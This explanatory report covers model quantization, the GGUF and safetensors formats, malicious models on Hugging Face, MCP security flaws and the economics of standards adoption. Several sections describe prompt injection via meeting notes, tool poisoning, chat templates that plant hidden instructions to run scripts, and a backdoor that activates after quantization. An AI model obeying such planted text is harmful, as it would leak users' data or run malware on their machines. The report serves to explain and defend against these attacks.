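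Each extra bit roughly halves the gap between quantization levels, which cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter. Newer methods, which have a K in their names, divide parameters into blocks of 256 and give smaller groups within each block their own scales.

Kurt compressed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, in 13 ways and gave each version the same five tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. The table shows four of the compressed versions and the original. The speeds are for a server working without a graphics chip.

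| Version | File size | Average score | School maths problems solved | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 77.6% | 2.8 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 77.5% | 5.0 |
| 5-bit (Q5_0) | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 79.1% | 6.7 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 77.4% | 5.1 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 68.3% | 9.9 |

Compression to four or five bits barely changed scores on these tests, and Kurt warns that the 5-bit version's small lead over the original may be noise. The smallest version lost nine points in maths. A different 3-bit version, only 0.7 GB larger, averaged within a point of the original, so the number of bits does not fully predict quality.

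The 4-bit file averages 4.9 bits per parameter, slightly more than the nominal 4.5, because the software keeps some tensors at higher precision. At that rate, the company's 70-billion-parameter model would need about 43 GB.

These results come from one small model answering separate questions, and Kurt did not test tool calls. Small losses could matter more to an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. If compression lowered the chance of a correct call from 99% to 98%, for example, the chance of making 50 calls without an error would fall from 61% to 36%.

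### From Nvidia servers to laptops

A compressed model is useful only if a program can run it. Willison (2026) recalls that Meta's LLaMA, an early open-weight model, originally needed PyTorch and Nvidia hardware. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening, and Willison used it to run the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop.

The first jump in access came before GGUF existed. The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in a British register of file formats, dates the format to August 2023. The jump came from compression and a program that ran on common hardware, using an earlier file format.

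GGUF made that jump easier to repeat with other models. The GGML project, whose software llama.cpp uses for its calculations, designed GGUF so that one file contains everything a program needs to load the model and developers can add new information without breaking existing files. The same file works in llama.cpp and in apps built on it, such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. Hugging Face's *llama.cpp* gives one command for converting a model to GGUF and another for downloading and running a converted one. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to run GGUF files efficiently in Transformers, Hugging Face's library, according to the company's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026).

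The strongest open-weight models are still too big for a laptop. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so it would need roughly 620 GB even at 4.5 bits per parameter. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model on a capability index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top model.

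### Changing the model behind an agent

Once the model is running, the scaffolding can usually send it requests in OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions format. llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio all include a server that accepts this format, and the reply has the same layout whichever model generated it.

If a programmer wrote the company's scaffolding for OpenAI's service, switching to a local model may only require changing the address, the model's name and the access key. The MCP client and the calendar tools stay the same. With a plug-in, Pi, one of the seven scaffoldings in the GitHub experiment, can even find a local model automatically, according to the llama.cpp website.

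The new model may still do the job worse. The server uses a chat template to turn each request into text, and a faulty template can spoil tool calls that the model would otherwise get right. Different models also do better with different ways of presenting tools, as Qwen3-14B's uneven scores on household chores showed. A provider's special features may not work elsewhere if the copied format doesn't include them.

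Mozilla and the research firm SlashData published a survey of about 1,400 developers, half of whom used both open and closed models. Only 18% named fitting open models into existing systems as a problem, while 27% named the cost of computing. One would expect these results if developers could easily swap one kind of model for the other, but they may instead use the two kinds for separate jobs and never swap them.

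### How loading a file can run hidden code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python data. One kind of instruction makes Python call a function. This helps to rebuild complicated objects, but the instruction can call almost any function Python can find, including one that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with an added command that runs as the file loads and deletes everything on the disk.

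The same study lists ONNX among the formats open to injected code. But an ONNX file contains no Python instructions, so an attacker would need either extra code supplied with the model or a flaw in the program that reads the file.

A safetensors file has a header that describes the tensors, followed by their raw numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that loads it only copies numbers into memory. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the format also limits the header to 100 MB, which stops a malformed header from using up the computer's memory.

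Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining the safetensors library in March 2023, according to the firm's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). The results let Hugging Face and its partners, EleutherAI and Stability AI, move towards making safetensors their default, as EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports. Transformers now loads a model's safetensors version whenever there is one.

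Developers have also tried to make pickle safer. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to load most kinds of Python data from pickle files, and Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous instructions. But Hive Security describes two malicious models that got past the scanner because their makers had compressed them with 7z instead of the usual ZIP. Safetensors avoids the need for a scanner to recognise each new trick, because the format has no function calls for an attacker to hide.

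The security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of the models. This percentage is a poor estimate of how many are malicious, because a suspicious instruction can be harmless.

### Dangers that a safe format leaves

Safetensors protects users when they load a model's parameters, but people often download other files with them. In May 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) found a Hugging Face page that copied an OpenAI model's page and included a script for loading the model. On Windows, the script installed software that steals passwords. The page showed over 200,000 downloads within a day, though HiddenLayer thinks someone probably inflated the number.

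Attackers can also get in through chat templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the site had 226,310 GGUF collections at the time. About one in 45,000 was therefore malicious.

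Three of the five models targeted agents. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The user never saw this text. The template could only produce text, so the attack needed an agent with access to a command line.

The other two carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Their maker added it after the last tensor, in a part of the file that llama.cpp never reads. Days after uploading the first, the maker changed both templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

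Safetensors would have blocked the hidden program, because its loader rejects a file with extra data at the end, but not the templates, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. Templates are readable text, though, so users can inspect them, and developers can use them for protection. Pillar Security wrote a template that marks the user's text as untrusted. Together with a safety-minded system prompt, it raised seven models' refusal rates by an average of 12.5% on attempts to get around their safeguards.

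Harmful behaviour in the parameters is harder to spot, since the file contains only ordinary numbers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack that exploits quantisation. In the earlier example, 0.034 and 0.026 both round to 0.03. An attacker can adjust the original parameters until the model behaves well, but keep each one close enough to a harmful value that both round to the same number. In one set of results, the planted behaviour appeared in 0.4% of cases with the original model and in 60–68% after compression to four, five or six bits. Someone who tests only the original would miss it, so the company should test the compressed file it plans to use.

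### Have formats made open models spread faster?

Before anyone can convert a model to GGUF, a developer has to train it and release its parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

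Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because some developers tune their models to tests they can see.

File formats do not shorten this delay, but they can shorten the time between a model's release and when someone without a data centre can run it, and they reduce the skill needed to do so. LLaMA is the clearest case, because the same model went from needing Nvidia hardware to running on a laptop.

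GGUF is the usual format for compressed models. Pillar Security counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and about 88% were in GGUF. But like the number of published MCP servers, this count measures uploads, and many of the files may have few users. Better evidence would come from comparing models that ran in llama.cpp on release day with similar models that llama.cpp did not support until weeks later. If the format matters, the first group should gain users sooner.

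Open models are popular, but much of their use does not depend on GGUF. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and a DeepSeek model became the first open model to lead in weekly requests. OpenRouter's customers send their requests to other companies' servers and never handle a model file, so the shared request format probably matters more to them than the file format.

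Developers still face obstacles to running models, even though loading them has become easier. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach finished products. Developers most often named computing costs, security and maintenance as obstacles. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, blames the gap on poor tools. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed poorly.

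### Wider access and altered copies

Running a model locally helps people whom commercial services serve poorly or not at all. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. Local use also lets an organisation keep its data on its own computers. Researchers can examine or change the parameters directly, which providers of closed models normally do not allow.

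The same freedom lets people remove a model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. The maker of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have, whereas a company that runs a closed model can repair a safeguard for all its users at once.

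Anyone with a model's parameters can alter them in any format, but GGUF makes the altered copies easier to share and run. This probably matters most for small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. An attacker who wanted a large model for such work could rent a server instead of using a laptop version.

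Model-sharing sites can remove a harmful model, but not copies on other sites. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious GGUF models by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). That day, an identical copy of one of the files was still available from Ollama, where people had downloaded it 173 times.

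## What new risks does a shared tool protocol create?

A company that has checked its model file for hidden code still has to decide which MCP servers to trust. To move Thursday's budget meeting, an agent needs two of them, one for the calendar and one for email. Each server can access an account and supplies text that goes into the model's prompt. A failure can come from a fault in MCP's rules, in the official software kits (code libraries that help developers follow those rules), in a single product, or in the model that reads the text.

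| Where the fault lies | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | It allows a way of registering apps that most developers get wrong | MCP's maintainers, and then everyone who used the old rule |
| An official kit | A malicious web page can reach a server on the visitor's own computer | The kit's maintainers, and then every product that updates |
| One server or app | A tool opens files outside the folder it should stay in | That product's developer |
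| The model | It obeys a sentence in a meeting invitation | The model's developer, but only in part |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws in MCP software, found in public records up to February 2026. Eleven were in servers, eight in client apps and five in development kits. In 18 of the 24, a program failed to check its input properly, a kind of mistake that long predates MCP. Three critical flaws were in Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. One of the server's tools passed the model's arguments to Git without checking them, so an argument could add an extra command. Anthropic has since fixed it.

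Such records cover faults in code. They say little about the last row of the table.

### Text that the model obeys

A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one stretch of text, and nothing forces it to treat only the user's part as instructions. Suppose someone adds a note to the budget meeting that asks AI assistants to send the guest list to an outside address. An agent that reads the note while looking up the meeting might do so. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists the failure to separate input from instructions separately from ordinary failures to check input. A program can reject an invalid date, but it has no comparable test for a harmful sentence.

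A shared protocol like MCP can increase the danger by making it easy to give one agent both a tool that reads strangers' text and a tool that sends email. MCP did not create this problem, since a private connector would pass the same note to the model.

In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains harmful text. The text reaches the model as soon as the client passes on the server's list of tools, even if the agent never calls that tool. MCP increases this risk because it lets an agent load descriptions written by strangers, whereas a company's own programmers write the descriptions for its private connectors. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns that a server can alter its tools after a user has approved them, and that a malicious server can override the tools of a trusted one connected to the same agent. HashiCorp's threat model excludes weaknesses in the underlying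 AI model, so customers have to address those separately.

Bucknall and colleagues compare tool poisoning with phishing, which exploits the person reading an email rather than the email protocol. They add that human gullibility is fairly stable, while companies replace their models every few months. A new model may be less vulnerable to last year's attacks or vulnerable to different ones, so a company cannot assume that old test results still hold.

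Tool descriptions can also help defend against attacks. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that only 7% of the descriptions mentioned any security restriction. They added warnings about misuse and had the model review each planned call before making it. With both changes, 0.13% of attacks succeeded on a set of 792 malicious prompts. But the flaw in the server's code remains, and anyone who can send the server a request without going through a model can still exploit it.

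### Borrowed authority

A calendar server holds a token that lets it change the calendar. Someone who lacks permission to change the calendar may be able to get the server to do it for them, without stealing a password. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a server that connects many agents to another company's service and uses a single identity there. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip the approval page next time. An attacker who registers a program with the same server could then use the approval the user gave a different program. To prevent this, the server must record consent separately for each program and ask the user before it contacts the service.

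Many MCP servers do not distinguish between callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.4% of 6,137 servers either lacked authorisation or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. Huang and colleagues contrast this with an agent that sends requests directly to a service, which can then check each one. When an MCP server relays the requests, the service can identify only the server.

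How much this matters depends on who can reach the server. A stored approval does little harm on a local server that exchanges text only with the client that started it, because that client is the only caller. A server open to a network may have many callers. The 46.4% therefore doesn't measure how many servers a stranger could misuse. A private connector can have the same weakness if a company runs it as a shared service for all its agents.

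### The Postmark server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. Someone unconnected with it published an MCP server that let agents send messages through Postmark. Bucknall and colleagues recount that this unofficial server gained users' trust over 15 versions before a new version began secretly copying their emails to an outside server.

If the agent in the meeting example had used this server, the model would have called the tool to send a message to six people, and the user might have approved that. The server would then have added the hidden copy. It could still have truthfully reported that the message had gone to all six. Nothing visible to the model or the user would have looked suspicious, and the server would have needed only the permission it already had, to send email.

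No rule in MCP's message format could have exposed this. The registry's name check could have shown that the publisher was not Postmark, but not that the publisher would later turn dishonest. Users who stayed on a reviewed version would have been safe until they updated.

A private connector is open to the same attack if its programmers build it on a downloaded package. MCP makes the attack easier by giving strangers a standard way to offer ready-made tools that work with other people's accounts.

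### Configured commands and the OX Security report

In April 2026 the company OX Security reported what it considered a critical flaw in the official MCP kits. To start a local server, a client runs a command from its settings. The kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can change the settings can run any program on the computer, not just an MCP server.

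OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* names the MCP development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust, which have over 150 million downloads in total, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported flaws in ten products. Some of the products let visitors enter the command through a web page. In Windsurf, a code editor, text the agent read could change the settings and run a command without the user clicking anything. OX lists three of the ten products as patched. The researchers also got a harmless test package into nine of 11 MCP directories.

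OX asked Anthropic to change the kits so they would start only predefined servers or run only commands on an approved list. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic's position is that MCP is designed on the assumption that its settings are trustworthy, so the app's developer must keep strangers from changing them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats servers the same way. It states that running a local server already means running its code, and that the connection between client and server "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine either program.

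This behavior was already known. Cantina, a security firm, points to notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March that describe local connections as "arbitrary local binary execution". ARMO, another security firm, argues that OX's reasoning would also count against Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, which has run commands from its configuration files since about 2015 without anyone calling that a critical flaw.

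Anthropic is right that a tool for starting programs has to start programs. A list of approved programs would also be weak protection. One of OX's own ten cases is a product that had such a list, and an attacker could get around it by passing extra arguments to a permitted program. And an attacker who persuades someone to install a malicious server can put the harmful code in the server itself, as a reader who develops agent software pointed out in a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

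OX's better argument is that the assumption of trustworthy settings failed repeatedly in practice. When ten products contain much the same mistake, the kit probably makes that mistake too easy to make. Starting only predefined servers would have addressed this more directly than filtering commands. But Bucknall and colleagues note that this change would have broken the way every existing local server starts and required every server's author to publish a description in a new format.

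Other remedies take less work. MCP's guidance already requires apps with one-click installation to show the user the exact command and get approval before running it, though this doesn't protect a web page that accepts commands from visitors. Another proposal, in the bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, is to make developers set an explicit option whenever a command can vary while the program runs. The kit cannot detect where a command came from, so this would depend on developers admitting that their commands can vary, but it would make risky code easy for reviewers to find.

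OX's figure of 200,000 warrants more caution than its findings on six live platforms, because a product that uses the kits is exposed only if an outsider can influence its settings, and many products don't allow that.

### The registration flaw

The clearest case of a weakness that began in the specification is in how clients register with authorisation servers. On the web, a developer usually registers an app with each service by hand. With thousands of clients and servers, manual registration would bring back the N×M problem that MCP was meant to solve. The March 2025 specification therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client sends its details to the authorisation server and immediately receives an identifier.

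A client registers a return address with the authorisation server. When a user approves the client's request, the server sends a code to that address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. If the server lets anyone register any address, an attacker can register a program with their own address. If a user then follows a link to the real login page and approves the request, the server sends the code to the attacker.

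In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server, and 96.6% of the servers had a registration flaw. Some approval pages did not show where the authorization code would be sent, and some servers accepted identifiers that nobody had registered. The researchers checked each flaw by hand but stopped before taking over any real account.

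The 119 servers were not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues began with 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been the most carefully run. The result shows that developers who offer dynamic registration to the public nearly always get it wrong, but it does not give an error rate for all servers with logins.

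In November 2025 MCP changed its preferred method for identifying clients. A client now gives a web address, and the authorisation server fetches the client's details from there. An attacker can no longer attach a false return address to a well-known app without controlling that app's web page. But an attacker could submit an address inside the authorisation server's private network and make the server contact it. MCP's guidance recommends blocking such addresses.

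The old method remains as a fallback because removing it would cut off clients and servers that support only that method. Zhou and colleagues published their results six months after the change, so the better rule in the specification had not yet made existing servers safe.

### How common are weak servers?

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) is a census of the 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it automatically for patterns that suggest a weakness. The scanner flagged 11.1% for at least one high-severity problem.

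Kraishan then read a sample of the flagged code to see how often the scanner was right. For servers open to the network without proper protection, 30 of 42 alarms were real, or about 71%. Multiplying the 9.57% of servers flagged for this by 71% gives 6.83%. The same correction for the other high-severity problems gives these results:

| High-severity problem | Servers flagged | Real alarms in a sample of 42 | Corrected share |
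|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper protection | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Passing a caller's access token to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Unchecked input that could run a command | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | none to check | – |

The corrected shares add up to about 7.6%. Most of this comes from careless settings, such as turning off the login or accepting connections from any computer, and little comes from the attacks that get the most attention. The scanner looked for tool poisoning only in obvious wording, so it would have missed a disguised instruction. One person did all the checking, so the corrected figures are less certain than they look.

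Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Over a third of the 8,900 had rewritten their descriptions, which is often routine maintenance. The 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks that most of these moves were routine, but an installed client receives no notice and cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

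The census would probably have missed the Postmark case. The registry does not record servers' tool definitions, and Kraishan compared descriptions, package names and addresses across versions, not code. A new version of the same package with the same description would have counted as unchanged.

Silent changes may still be a useful warning sign, since servers that had them had about three times the odds of a high-severity alarm. Careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the alarms. A server's number of GitHub stars, by contrast, had almost no correlation with its number of alarms, so choosing a popular server gives users little protection.

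In *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a security researcher found 640 working servers on the open internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and confirmed 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One let callers of a document search tool alter the underlying database query. Another let a tool for fetching web pages reach the internal address where a cloud provider keeps a machine's credentials.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but many of those used a fixed key or another kind of login. The studies' figures for servers with no login at all are lower, and they differ a great deal:

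| Study | What the researchers examined | Share open or poorly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 41% had no login |
| Padilla | 464 live remote servers on 21 July | 23% had no login |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registered servers | 6.8% after correction |

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The registry includes many servers that run only on the user's own computer, while both live studies looked for servers that strangers could reach. Padilla also left out servers that refused every test message, which would tend to remove the better-protected ones.

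Not every open server is dangerous. When Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of servers without logins, most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database with over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Many open servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla found on 21 July, 41.6% were gone three days later, compared with 22% of those rated critical.

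The two approaches' results differ most on tool poisoning, which Padilla's software flagged on 47 of 414 servers and Kraishan's on none of 14,353. Padilla's tests also checked for tools that changed during a connection, a behavior that source code may not reveal. But the tests relied on indirect signs, and Padilla has not yet measured how often each kind of alarm is false. The 68 vulnerabilities he confirmed are stronger evidence than the 47 alarms.

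### One flaw in many products

Suppose 1,000 products each have their own connector, and each connector has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. About 20 products will be flawed, probably in different ways. If all 1,000 instead use the same kit, which also has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the average is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that no product is affected and a 2% chance that all of them are.

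The two chances are unlikely to be equal in practice. More people examine a popular kit than a private connector, which should make flaws rarer. But attackers also have more reason to study it, because one method can work against many targets. Shi and colleagues argue that a standard way of calling tools also makes it easier to write an attack that works on several servers.

One team can repair a flaw in a shared kit for everyone who uses it, whereas 20 teams with private connectors must each find their own flaws. The MCP project's policy is to check whether a flaw in one official kit affects the others and to release the fixes together, so that an attacker can't learn from the first repair how to attack products that use another kit. The TypeScript kit once allowed a malicious web page to reach a server running on the visitor's computer. He et al. describe the remedy as adding protection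 to the kit's connection code, so that other developers could use it without designing their own.

But a fix to a kit does not reach a product until the product's developer installs the new version. OX's claim that a single change would protect every product "instantly" overlooks this. Padilla found that some developers of individual servers fixed a reported flaw within a day, while others did not answer for weeks or had abandoned code that was still running.

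The official kits also differ from one another, even though they implement the same standard. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 rules in a 2025 version of the specification and classed only 59 of them (21.5%) as binding in all circumstances. Developers may leave out the others in some situations, and the ten kits leave out different ones. For instance, when a server's list of tools changed, the TypeScript kit notified the client but the Python kit did not.

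Yang and colleagues' software found 1,270 missing rules across the kits and classed 1,265 of them as possible security risks. Because it flagged 99.6% of the gaps, the classification does little to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. Their main example is also weaker than it looks, because a malicious server could suppress the notification whichever kit it used. The maintainers' response is better evidence, since they acknowledged 20 of the 26 problems the researchers reported and gave five high priority. They also invited the researchers to add their software to the project's shared tests, which could turn hundreds of separate reports into checks that every kit has to pass.

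Most recorded failures have been in particular servers or apps rather than in a kit, including 19 of the 24 that He and colleagues confirmed. This is some evidence against the idea that shared standards mainly produce shared failures, although one flaw in a kit can expose more people than many flaws in little-used servers.

Nobody has measured whether private connectors fail less often. Companies rarely publish them, so their flaws seldom appear in public records and outsiders can't scan them in large numbers. A company that writes its own calendar and email connectors keeps strangers' tool descriptions out of its agent's prompt and doesn't depend on strangers' updates. But it has to find its own mistakes, including unchecked inputs, which Anthropic's programmers also missed.

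## Why does one standard beat another?

MCP spread quickly even though its early rules for registering clients were weak. Economists have argued since the 1980s that the best design does not always win, because network effects can make an early lead matter more than quality.

### A model of adoption

The best-known model comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Suppose programmers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must permanently choose standard A or standard B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each programmer who adopts a standard adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who arrives later.

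| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who prefer A | 10 + 0.1 × A's users | 8 + 0.1 × B's users |
| Programmers who prefer B | 8 + 0.1 × A's users | 10 + 0.1 × B's users |

At first, everyone follows their own preference. Suppose that, by chance, A reaches 45 users when B has only 24. For the next programmer who prefers B, A is worth 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 and B is worth 10 + 2.4 = 12.4, so she chooses A. In general, if A has a users and B has b, she chooses A when 8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, or a − b > 20. Once A leads by more than 20 users, both groups choose A, so B never gets another user. Likewise, if B gets more than 20 ahead, A never gets another user.

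Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the article, uses the theory of random walks to show that one standard must eventually take the whole market. With the numbers above, this takes 441 adopters on average, if anyone who values the two equally sticks with their natural preference. Each standard starts with a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of ten users raises A's chance to about 74%.

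Every programmer in the model can choose sensibly and all of them can still end up with the worse standard. Suppose that, to every programmer, A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each user, while B is worth 8 but would gain 0.3. The first programmer picks A, which makes A even better for the second, and so on. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 to the next one. B is still worth 8, but would have been worth 38 if everyone had chosen it. The first programmer would have chosen B with a subsidy of slightly more than 2, whereas the 101st would need more than 12.

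Arthur was mostly thinking of technologies that improve with use. A technology can also become more valuable as more people adopt it, because users want to connect with one another. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that adopters cannot switch later, use both standards or think ahead, and that no company owns A or B and promotes it. It also assumes that a standard keeps gaining value as more users join. Arthur notes that if this gain levels off, two technologies can share a market. A good translator, like the one for model request formats, has a similar effect because it lets users of one standard reach the users of another.

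### Expectations and tactics

Real adopters think ahead. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) cites work by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro on markets where buyers benefit from joining a large network. In such markets, a product can win merely because buyers expect it to.

Suppose A and B in the example have ten users each, but a programmer who prefers B expects A to grow to 200 users and B to stay at ten. She compares 8 + 20 = 28 for A with 10 + 1 = 11 for B, and chooses A even though it has no lead. If enough people share her expectation, it comes true. Arthur also found that expectations can make lock-in more likely.

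Companies therefore try to influence what buyers expect. In *The Art of Standards Wars*, Shapiro and Varian drew general strategies from past contests between incompatible technologies. Lecture slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006) give two basic tactics. One is to build a user base before a rival does, although rapid technical progress or a poor early product can undo the advantage. The other is to manage expectations, such as by announcing a product early, which backfires if the product never appears. The slides also list assets that help a company win, including existing users, patents, a good reputation and a supply of products that work with the standard.

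Alliances serve both tactics, since each ally brings its own customers and makes the standard look more likely to last. Openness makes allies easier to recruit, because a competitor has little reason to build on a specification that its owner can later charge for or change to suit the owner's products. The owner gives up some control in return for a larger market, and can still earn more with a tenth of a $100 million market than with all of a $5 million one.

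### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David used the QWERTY keyboard to argue that a market can settle on the wrong standard. Christopher Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other inventors soon sold typewriters that had no such arms to jam. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, with ten letters in its main row that could spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY as well.

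David's explanation begins with touch typing, which typists developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most employers had, so each new QWERTY user made the layout more useful to the rest. Manufacturers also adapted to the typists, because a factory could rearrange its keys cheaply but a typist could not easily retrain.

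August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival layout in 1932. David writes that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched to it sped up enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. He concluded that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. The Navy compared only 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given extra training on QWERTY, according to an Economist article reprinted by the Independent Institute. Three ergonomic studies cited in *The Fable of the Keys* put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and about 6%, far below the 20–40% in an Apple advertisement that David quotes.

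The size of the advantage matters because retraining takes time. With a 5% advantage, someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day. If retraining took 100 hours, they would need over two years of working days to recover that time, and many typists would be right not to switch.

The dispute is partly about what "lock-in" means. In *Reason*'s "Typing Errors" (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices influence later ones but reject the stronger claim that markets leave people stuck with choices that no longer make sense. To prove the stronger claim for a particular standard, a researcher would have to show that people did not switch to an alternative even though its benefits exceeded the full cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that researchers rarely show this.

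Their evidence weakens David's main example, but it does not contradict Arthur's mathematics, which shows only that a worse standard can win. The evidence is also of little help in judging whether the Ideal keyboard would have been a better choice in 1890, when few people had learned to type. For agent standards, this means that a standard's popularity is weak evidence that it is either good or bad.

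### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI is a closer precedent for agent protocols because, like them, both were rules for exchanging messages. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) partly supports the usual account, that engineers with working programs beat a slow committee, but it also shows how much governments helped TCP/IP.

OSI began in 1977 as a project of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended its first full meeting in 1978, and every proposal had to pass through four stages to become a standard. Computer scientists wanted to send each piece of data separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first. The delegates settled this basic design dispute by including both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated. IBM's representatives exploited such disputes to protect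 the company's business.

Bucknall and colleagues explain that the internet's engineers expected a proposal to come with a working implementation, so they found problems by running the software. The software was also free, while a company that wanted to follow OSI had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete but expensive, whereas TCP/IP was free and "you just have to load it".

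OSI lost to TCP/IP despite government support. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered government agencies to buy only computers that supported OSI, starting in August 1990. European governments also backed OSI.

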